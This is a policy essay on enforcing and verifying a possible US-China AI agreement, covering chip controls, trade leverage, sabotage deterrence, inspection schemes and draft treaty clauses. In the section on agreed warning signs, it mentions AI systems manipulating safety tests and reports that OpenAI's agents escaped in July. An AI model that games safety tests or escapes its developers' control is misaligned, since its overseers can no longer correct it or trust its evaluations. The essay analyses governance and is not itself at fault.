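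Chinese officials also have the Soviet precedent in mind. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist describes telling a Chinese counterpart how slowly Washington and Moscow had learned to cooperate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviets. McGuire himself notes that Chinese military strategists believe Soviet arms control concessions contributed to the country's decline. Extreme pressure might get such officials to negotiate, but it could also convince them that signing a deal would repeat the Soviet mistake.

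The two plans rest partly on different views of how much time there is. McGuire's plan requires controls to work until China loses hope of catching up, and AI in both countries would keep advancing in the meantime. Goldstein and Salib's bargain could start sooner. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect pacing to let China win the AI race misjudge Beijing's capabilities. If Vagle is right, the United States could safely offer the bargain now.

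### Leverage that is already spent

A penalty can deter China from breaching an agreement only if it would leave China worse off than complying. If the United States cuts off every chip it can before the agreement begins and keeps the cutoff in place afterwards, it cannot threaten a chip cutoff as the penalty for a breach.

In the earlier example, the closed state would gain 10 from a breach, and the chance of detection and response was 0.3. Suppose that losing all access to American chips would be a penalty of 40. If the United States holds this penalty in reserve, the expected penalty for a breach is 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is more than the gain, so the state complies. If the United States has already imposed three-quarters of the penalty, it can threaten only the remaining 10. The expected penalty falls to 3, and even certain detection and response would raise it only to 10, no more than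 the gain.

McGuire could reply that, with a long lead, better American models might detect more breaches, and a country two years behind might gain little from one secret training run. But a country that far behind could also become desperate enough to value the run more. His plan therefore depends heavily on reprisal, and he does not say what form it would take. The United States could recover its leverage by relaxing the controls as part of the final agreement and threatening to restore them, although this would give China some of the technology he wants to deny it.

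Remote access would suit this purpose better than selling chips, because a cloud company can close an account in minutes and leave the customer with no hardware to use. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) examines a scenario in which Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. Those providers could stop serving a company that broke an AI limit. The November rule could even help, because it requires licences rather than banning all access. Officials could grant licences after a deal and withdraw them after a breach. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, and Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also handles the AI talks.

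Washington has often used this leverage for other things. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of the more capable H200. Bauerle Danzman (2026) argues in *A Strategy of Extraction* that such deals are displacing America's technology competition policy. Once Washington trades away chip controls for cash or soybean purchases, it can no longer use them to enforce an AI agreement.

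### Substitutes, smugglers and copied models

Controls also encourage China to replace the technology they block. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the Biden administration's chip controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, and Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* names Huawei as the main beneficiary. Researchers at the Federal Reserve found that Chinese companies turned to suppliers outside the United States, according to Lawfare. But Beijing had already set out by 2015 to build its own chip industry, well before the controls began, so the controls probably sped up a policy that would have continued anyway.

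In its December study, Rhodium estimated how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two American policies:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement of chip and remote-access controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

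Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in each column. But if strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, as their critics believe, the fast-growth figure for strict enforcement should be compared with the slow-growth figure for the first policy, and both are 5. In that case, the controls would not have increased the US lead in compute by 2030, and China would depend far less on the United States. Over the next two years, however, strict enforcement looks much more effective, which is a reason to use the leverage soon.

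Beijing is also deliberately limiting its dependence. In September 2025 its internet regulator told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, and The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) says China did not want the chips Trump later offered. This makes it harder to sell or rent China enough compute to make a later cutoff painful.

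China's leverage weakens in the same way. After China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan found other suppliers and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company that is building a large magnet factory. An agreement that depended on today's leverage would weaken as the United States and China found substitutes, even if neither broke it.

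Smuggling weakens a cutoff immediately. In March 2026, American prosecutors accused three people linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, of diverting about $2.5 billion in servers to China, according to the tracker *AI International Competition*. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The documented profits from smuggling are far larger than the budget of the agency that enforces American export controls, according to American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*.

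Enforcement can also fail for political reasons. American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium cites press reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November, after the reports appeared.

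In the numerical example, the closed state would cheat again if smugglers replaced only a quarter of what a complete cutoff removed. The penalty would fall from 40 to 30, and its expected value from 12 to 9.

Distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, lets a company stay close behind with less compute of its own. Like chip smuggling, it weakens the leverage the United States gets from its lead. The delays at Z.AI suggest that companies can make distillation much harder, but Chinese engineers are also finding other ways to save compute. In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and said a new design let the model match others about three or four times its size.

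### The October 2025 truce

The United States and China have already used their leverage against each other. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half-owned by companies already on it, which would have brought thousands more Chinese firms under export controls. Ten days later China announced much broader restrictions on rare earths. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export many products containing even tiny amounts of them, and China would have reviewed exports for use in advanced chips case by case. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff.

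Trump and Xi settled the dispute on 30 October in South Korea. The United States suspended its new ownership rule and China its new rare-earth restrictions, both for a year. The Wire China concluded that the Chinese restrictions had forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls.

This weakens a plan that relies on American penalties. Suppose American intelligence discovered a secret Chinese training run and Washington responded by cutting off chips. China could respond by cutting off rare earths, and the American president would have to decide whether punishing the breach was worth letting car factories close. If China expected the president to back down, the threat would not deter it. Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation will probably keep the United States from committing fully to either looser or stricter controls.

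But China's leverage could also help an agreement, because it gives Beijing a way to hold the United States to its word. An American president who wanted to leave an AI limit after an election would have to consider what losing Chinese magnets would do to the economy, and no American court could impose that kind of economic harm. Chinese leaders who doubt American promises might therefore trust an agreement more if they kept this leverage, even though it would also make American penalties harder to carry out.

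The truce shows that rivals who distrust each other can hold back for a while when each can hurt the other. EconoTimes' *APEC Trade and AI Agenda Coincides with Separate Trump-Xi-Putin Talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended its suspension of a 24% tariff on American goods by just two months, while keeping a separate 10% tariff. The Shenzhen meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip rule would test the improved relations between the two countries. An AI limit would need to last for years, and an arrangement that both sides renew every few months gives little assurance of that.

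### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

Besides using trade as leverage, the United States and China could deter each other by threatening sabotage, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. If either country made a bid to dominate the world with AI, the other would disable the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

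Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a series of increasingly drastic steps that a government could take against a rival's AI projects. It would begin by spying on them. It could then secretly interfere with a training run, for example through an employee who tampers with the data. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. They thought the great powers were already in this situation, because data centres are hard to defend. To make it more stable, they suggested that governments state their intentions clearly and build data centres away from cities.

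Sabotage would deter a breach mainly by reducing the expected gain from cheating, since a country has less reason to start a secret training run if it expects its rival to wreck it. The threat doesn't depend on trade, so it could remain after China learned to make its own chips. Both sides could make it. American agencies reported in February 2024 that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, and China could find most large American data centres on public maps.

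A serious weakness is the lack of an obvious red line. Everyone can recognize a nuclear strike, but a bid for AI dominance could look like an ordinary, if very large, commercial project. An agreement could define a line, perhaps as a training run above a fixed size. Such a run would still be hard to detect, and a mistake could mean attacking a country that had kept its promise, which would be far worse than imposing a tariff by mistake.

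Secret sabotage also makes a poor warning. Training runs often fail because of software bugs and broken hardware, so Chinese engineers might mistake an American attack for an ordinary failure. The attack would then delay one run without deterring the next. China might also retaliate after an ordinary failure that it mistook for an attack.

Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage delays a determined effort but seldom ends it. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed thousands more. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded Iraq's secret nuclear weapons work. Sabotage might work even less well against AI, because a laboratory can store copies of a trained model in several places.

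Bombing a data centre in China would be an act of war against a nuclear-armed state. An American president might well tolerate a breach instead, and Chinese leaders could predict this. A rival is least likely to believe the threats that would do most damage to an AI project if carried out.

### Would a democracy carry out the threat?

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that arms negotiators worried too much about detection. In "After Detection—What?" (Foreign Affairs, 1961), he argued that a country considering a breach would ask what the other side would do after finding out. International condemnation was unlikely to hurt the violator much, so the injured country would have to respond itself, and a democratic government might fail to do so. Its leaders might doubt the evidence, fear the cost of rearming or hate to admit that their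 treaty had failed.

British politics in the 1930s fits this account. In November 1936 Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that if he had asked voters a few years earlier to support rearmament against Germany, he would certainly have lost the election. More recently, the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Trump administration had shelved plans to punish China's Ministry of State Security for a vast hack of American phone companies, to avoid endangering the trade truce.

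Critics can draw another asymmetry from Iklé's argument. An open state might be slower not only to commit a breach but also to punish one, because carmakers, farmers and chip companies can lobby against retaliation. China's leaders can ignore such complaints more easily, but they still have to worry about unemployment and growth, and they too settled in October 2025.

One way to reduce the need for political will is to make the penalty automatic. Licences to rent or buy American chips could expire every few months unless officials certified that China was complying. The licences would then lapse if the president did nothing, and a president who wanted to spare China would have to act publicly. Someone would still have to judge whether China had complied.

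Automatic penalties have a mixed record in American law. A 1994 law required sanctions on countries such as India and Pakistan if they tested nuclear weapons. India still tested in May 1998, but President Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions within days. By July Congress had exempted loans for farm exports, because American wheat growers were about to lose sales to Pakistan. In October Congress let the president waive most of the remaining sanctions for a year.

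China benefited from a similar retreat. For two decades its normal access to the American market ended each year unless the president renewed it. In 1993 Clinton made the next renewal depend on progress on human rights. A year later, after American companies lobbied hard to keep the trade, he acknowledged that China had not made enough progress but renewed its access anyway and dropped the condition. Nvidia and the cloud companies would put the same pressure on an automatic chip cutoff, so it would deter China best if Congress made it difficult to waive.

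## Which agreement designs would work without good faith?

An automatic penalty needs evidence to trigger it. If that evidence came mainly from newspapers, lawsuits and employees who speak out, it would accumulate mainly against the United States. Negotiators could avoid this by choosing obligations that each country can check for itself, and by ensuring that a country that cheats gains little before the other side responds.

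### People, proofs and hardware

In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety. The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. Other proposals show what each might involve.

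Agreement designs that work without good faith all need a claim precise enough to check. "Our models are safe" is too vague. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives better examples, such as the claim that certain chips are only running finished models and not training new ones. The paper comes from Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

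Oversight relies on people, such as auditors who read records and employees who answer questions. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think governments could set up checks on staff fairly quickly, but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement alone. These checks would also work much worse in a closed state. When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, for example, scientists at first refused to talk to them without a government official present.

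Inspectors who can measure things depend less on candour. The American inspectors at Votkinsk, for example, didn't need any Soviet citizen to confide in them. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recounts that 30 Americans lived beside the Soviet missile factory there for 13 years and watched every truck that left.

With cryptographic proof, one country runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right code processed the right data but sees only the result, as an article in Lawfare explains. The mathematics works the same way in Beijing and Washington. But a laboratory could prove that one training run stayed under a cap while carrying out another on undeclared computers, and it is much harder to show that no undeclared data centre exists than to show what a declared one is doing.

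Infrastructure checks track the physical things that AI needs, above all chips. Factories make a limited number of them, so a secret laboratory cannot be using any chip that inspectors can account for. Chips are harder to trace than uranium, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, which chips do not give off.

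Proofs and hardware checks at declared data centres could therefore work almost as well in a closed state as in an open one. But a leak would still be more likely to expose a hidden American site than a hidden Chinese one.

### The Oxford scheme

Harack and colleagues, whose report comes from a research group at the University of Oxford, deliberately assume that the problem is hard. They suppose that companies can spread a training run over many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armed forces use AI for secret work that a treaty must also cover. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

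1. Each country declares its AI data centres. Both countries inspect the hardware, then monitor it continuously so that nobody can tamper with it.
2. Devices on the network cables turn the data that passes through them into cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string that works like a fingerprint. It does not reveal the data, but the owner cannot later substitute different data without the fingerprints failing to match.
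3. The two countries jointly build and guard a separate data centre, where neither can read the other's files.
4. The country under examination sends its real code and data there in encrypted form. The computers confirm that these match the commitments, then test whether the work followed the rules.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

Intelligence agencies would keep looking for undeclared data centres. For a cap on training runs, the test could be the total number of operations in each run, including any parts that a company had split between sites.

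The AI chips themselves could produce the commitments, because some leading chips already have the necessary security features. Adding new features would be slower and would probably require help from Nvidia and Huawei. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so each country might suspect the other of hiding something inside. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed tracking the location of exported chips.

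Separate devices on the network could be much simpler, and the two countries could make them together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, but they leave open what the network scheme would cost and how long it would take on a large scale.

The two countries would also have to choose a location for the shared data centre. The United States could seize a centre in Nevada if the agreement collapsed, and China would weigh that risk before sending any files. A third country might be more acceptable to both.

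Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They expect AI in weapons to be difficult to check even then, which weakens the prospects for turning the Shenzhen understanding on military AI into a treaty.

### A draft treaty, clause by clause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on AI far beyond human ability, has proposed a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, used about four times that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would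 need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and either could refuse.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that would avoid monitoring, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the banned amount.

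The draft also restricts research, to keep better algorithms from undermining its limits on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a laboratory could do with 10^22 operations what had once taken 10^24.

The same words would have different effects in the two countries:

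| Clause | Side bound more tightly | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large runs | United States | It gives up its lead |
| Moving chips to declared sites | United States | It has more chips, and private owners could demand compensation |
| Foreign approval of medium-sized runs | United States | Its companies keep more of their methods secret |
| On-site inspections | China | Outsiders know less about its facilities |
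| Restrictions on research | Unclear | American leaks are likelier, but American courts might strike the law down |
| Whistleblower channels | United States | A Chinese employee who used one could face espionage charges |

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would cede the American lead, but they consider racing more dangerous. Contrary to the critics' expectations, the research clause could also bind the United States less tightly than China. American scientists could challenge it as a violation of free speech, and a court that agreed would loosen the American obligation. Chinese scientists would have no such recourse.

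The whistleblower clause is probably the most lopsided. Scher and colleagues want protected channels through which employees could report hidden chips to the body that runs the agreement. Beijing could change its espionage law to permit this, but engineers would also have to believe the change was genuine. Scher and colleagues would also use supply records, power data and intelligence.

The draft also allows challenge inspections, but they must be approved by consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Taken alone, that article would let either country block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes to stop it.

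A good voting rule may not be enough, since no country had used this one by 2025. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, observe that countries tend not to make formal challenges when the suspect has a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so no government has to make an accusation. An automatic trigger would suit an AI agreement well, because the United States and China are powerful enough to discourage challenges without a patron.

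### Agreed warning signs

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the U.S. and China should agree in advance on signs of approaching danger instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit for AI. These signs could include AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing. If they showed that a dangerous ability was coming faster than the safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before anyone reached that ability.

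This design requires less of both governments at the start, since neither has to stop anything until the warning signs appear. A Chinese leader who thinks American researchers exaggerate the danger could sign, expecting that the pause would never come.

Many of the signs would appear first inside a laboratory, however, and the two countries may not disclose them equally. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, the company disclosed it within weeks. A Chinese company might tell only Beijing about a similar escape. If a warning sign paused only the country where it appeared, the United States would probably pause more often than China, and companies everywhere would have a reason not to look for warning signs. A pause that applied to both countries whichever one reported the sign would be fairer, but a government could avoid it by not reporting. Jumps in computing are a better trigger because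 satellites and chip records can reveal some of them.

*I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) takes its model for enforcement from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Experts from other countries review how well each member applies the standards. The task force publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky. In 2021, researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated that being on the "grey list" cut the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average.

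Wagman prefers this model to nuclear arms control because private companies develop AI on commercial equipment, whereas governments built nuclear weapons at identifiable sites. She would have independent panels assess both companies and states. Those that comply would get access to markets, and those that do not would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but wants a wider coalition, such as the G20, to pressure both countries.

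The task force has been much better at disciplining small countries than large ones. It has never put the United States or China on a list, even though it found in 2016 that the United States did not comply with its standard on revealing who owns companies. The task force also pursues criminals whom most governments want to catch, while an AI limit would restrict work that governments want to continue.

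### Limiting what a cheat can gain

Negotiators can also divide a large promise into small ones. In the earlier numerical example, the closed state would gain 10 from a breach and expect to lose 6. If the agreement had two stages and the state could gain only 5 by cheating at each, it would comply at both, provided that it still expected to lose 6 for a breach at either stage. Thomas Schelling recommended this approach in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It is weakest at the last stage, when there is no cooperation left to lose.

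*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends starting by exchanging testing methods and conducting joint evaluations, then exploring checks on hardware later. The incident alert system that the two governments have announced could be one such step. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use the AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Washington would also lose little by preparing them if no agreement followed.

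Governments can take small steps quickly. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment abroad and at sea, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. But there were no inspections, and American officials still doubt that Russia completed its cuts.

A short term is another way to limit the loss. If the agreement lapsed every six months unless both sides renewed it, they would have to review the evidence well before the 12 months that a cheat needed to catch up in Li Gan's simulation. China would also risk only a few months of restraint on the promise of an American president who might soon leave office. But each renewal would give opponents in either country a chance to end the agreement.

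A snapback clause restores penalties, or frees the other party from its obligations, once someone finds a breach. The best-known example is in the Iran nuclear deal, which let any participant complain to the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

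Russia and China refused to recognize the result. Snapback bypassed their vetoes but could not make them enforce sanctions. It would be easier to enforce under a bilateral AI limit, because each country could stop observing the cap or cancel the other's chip licences. But someone would still have to decide whether a breach had occurred. If the American president could decide alone, snapback would be an even quicker way to leave the agreement than withdrawal. A joint technical panel could decide instead, with each country free to act if the panel missed a deadline.

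The injured country must also be able to resume work quickly, or being freed from the cap would help it little. Letting companies keep running existing models would preserve that ability and reduce the value of a secret head start, but it would also make open breakout faster. Scher and colleagues think that if every country dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. The United States would benefit most from this choice because it has far more compute.

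### One cap, three ways of checking it

Suppose that both countries accept the cap of 3 × 10^26 operations used earlier to illustrate the computing power at Horinger. At 30% of their rated speed, H100s need about 5.85 million chip-days to reach it, where a chip-day is one H100 running for one day. The amount of forbidden computing, measured in multiples of the cap, is therefore

chips × days before a response ÷ 5.85 million

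The response times below are guesses, except that the four years come from the secret American germ projects.

Under **self-reporting**, each government sends the other a list of its large training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that such reporting does not replace outside checks. Any laboratory could cheat with its government's help, even at a publicly known site. If an American company used 100,000 chips and a leak brought a response after six months, it would have reached about 3 times the computing limit. A Chinese laboratory, or a classified American one, might continue for four years and reach 25 times the limit.

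**National intelligence alone.** If American agencies took a year to learn about the run from an informant and persuade the president to respond, a Chinese laboratory with 100,000 chips would reach about 6 times the cap in that time. Leaks would still expose the American company after six months.

A smaller hidden site might go undetected for longer. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates from a single analysis that outsiders can detect a facility with about 10,000 H100s, and the smallest detectable size is unknown. But 10,000 chips would need 19 months to reach the cap even once.

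Under **shared hardware checks with inspections**, a forbidden run on 100,000 declared chips would reach only about a quarter of the cap if the joint data centre tested samples of recorded work every two weeks. A cheat would therefore need undeclared chips. With 10,000 of them and a year before inspectors arrived, it would reach about 60% of the cap.

| Method | Who could cheat | Who would notice | Computing before a response |
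|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Any laboratory with its government's help | American employees and reporters; in China, probably nobody who could speak | 3 times the cap for the American company, 25 for a secret state project |
| Intelligence alone | A laboratory with a good cover story | Foreign agencies, plus American leaks | 3 times the cap for the American company, 6 for the Chinese laboratory |
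| Shared checks | A state with undeclared chips | Both countries' inspectors and agencies | 0.6 of the cap with 10,000 hidden chips |

The last result depends on how many chips stay hidden. If China hid 1.5 million H100-equivalents (the AI Futures Project's median estimate) and used them all on one model, it would reach the cap in about four days. This is why Scher and colleagues insist on locating existing chips as well as tracking new ones. Nobody yet knows how well a determined state could hide its chips.

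### Inspectors see more than they need

In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation of why countries seldom agree to limit weapons. A country needs to see enough of its rival's activities to be confident that the rival is complying, but the rival can reveal only so much before it becomes easier to attack. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, no agreement is possible, even when both would prefer restraint.

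Iraq shows that a government can have good reason to fear inspections. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he thought foreign powers would use what they learned against his regime. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq.

AI inspections could be just as revealing. Daley writes that a monitor checking a training run might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information could show how fast the country can mobilize its computing and which buildings are used for military work. Harack and colleagues note that an inspection reveals nothing new if the rival's spies already know what it would show, so China would probably expose more state secrets than the United States. American companies, however, might expose more valuable commercial secrets.

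The Oxford scheme is meant to answer this objection by giving inspectors a result instead of the files. Daley accepts that a well-designed proof can limit what it reveals directly. But a long series of results could still show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when analysts combine them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. AI will make such analysis easier, and a country has to consider what future systems might extract from records its rival has kept.

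Daley argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better analysis helps a monitor detect cheating, but also helps it spy. The country under inspection responds by handing over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents at home cite that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying.

In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were based on how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, not on seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. Negotiators could narrow an AI limit in the same way, until it covered only what satellites can see.

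Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected country can itself confirm what the other side collected and kept. He also proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test possible evasions, so that opponents could not treat every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not stop it, and he considers them unproven against a hostile state.

The cycle is not inevitable. By 1988 the Soviet government, which had once resisted a handful of inspections a year, was letting American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories. A change of leader did more to bring this about than any new instrument, so the example is weak evidence that an agreement can work without good faith.

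### What exists and what does not

| Component | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellites and other national technical means | In use |
| Security features that let chips vouch for their work | On some leading chips, but doubtful against a skilled state attacker |
| Checking a chip's location by timing its replies | Feasible with existing technology |
| Recording network traffic and repeating samples of the work | Prototype |
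| Joint data centre, shared chip register and AI inspectorate | Only proposed |

The timing method works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a trusted server within a few thousandths of a second, it cannot be on another continent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using such checks to enforce export controls now, which would also test the method for a later agreement. The checks can reveal that a chip has moved but can't stop anyone from using it.

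Amodo is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot records network traffic and repeats some of the computations elsewhere to see whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a startup, has equipped racks of H100s so that a government-funded team can try to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. These experiments are useful, but a rack holds a tiny fraction of the chips in a large data centre, and a hostile government would have more time and money than a test team.

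American and Soviet scientists also had to turn experiments into methods that a treaty could use. In 1988 each country let the other bring instruments to its test site and measure a nuclear explosion, and two years later they agreed on new checks for a treaty they had signed in 1974. Another group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that governments later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks there won't be that much time with AI and wants shorter rounds of joint testing, which could begin unofficially.

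An inspectorate would also need people who understand frontier AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.
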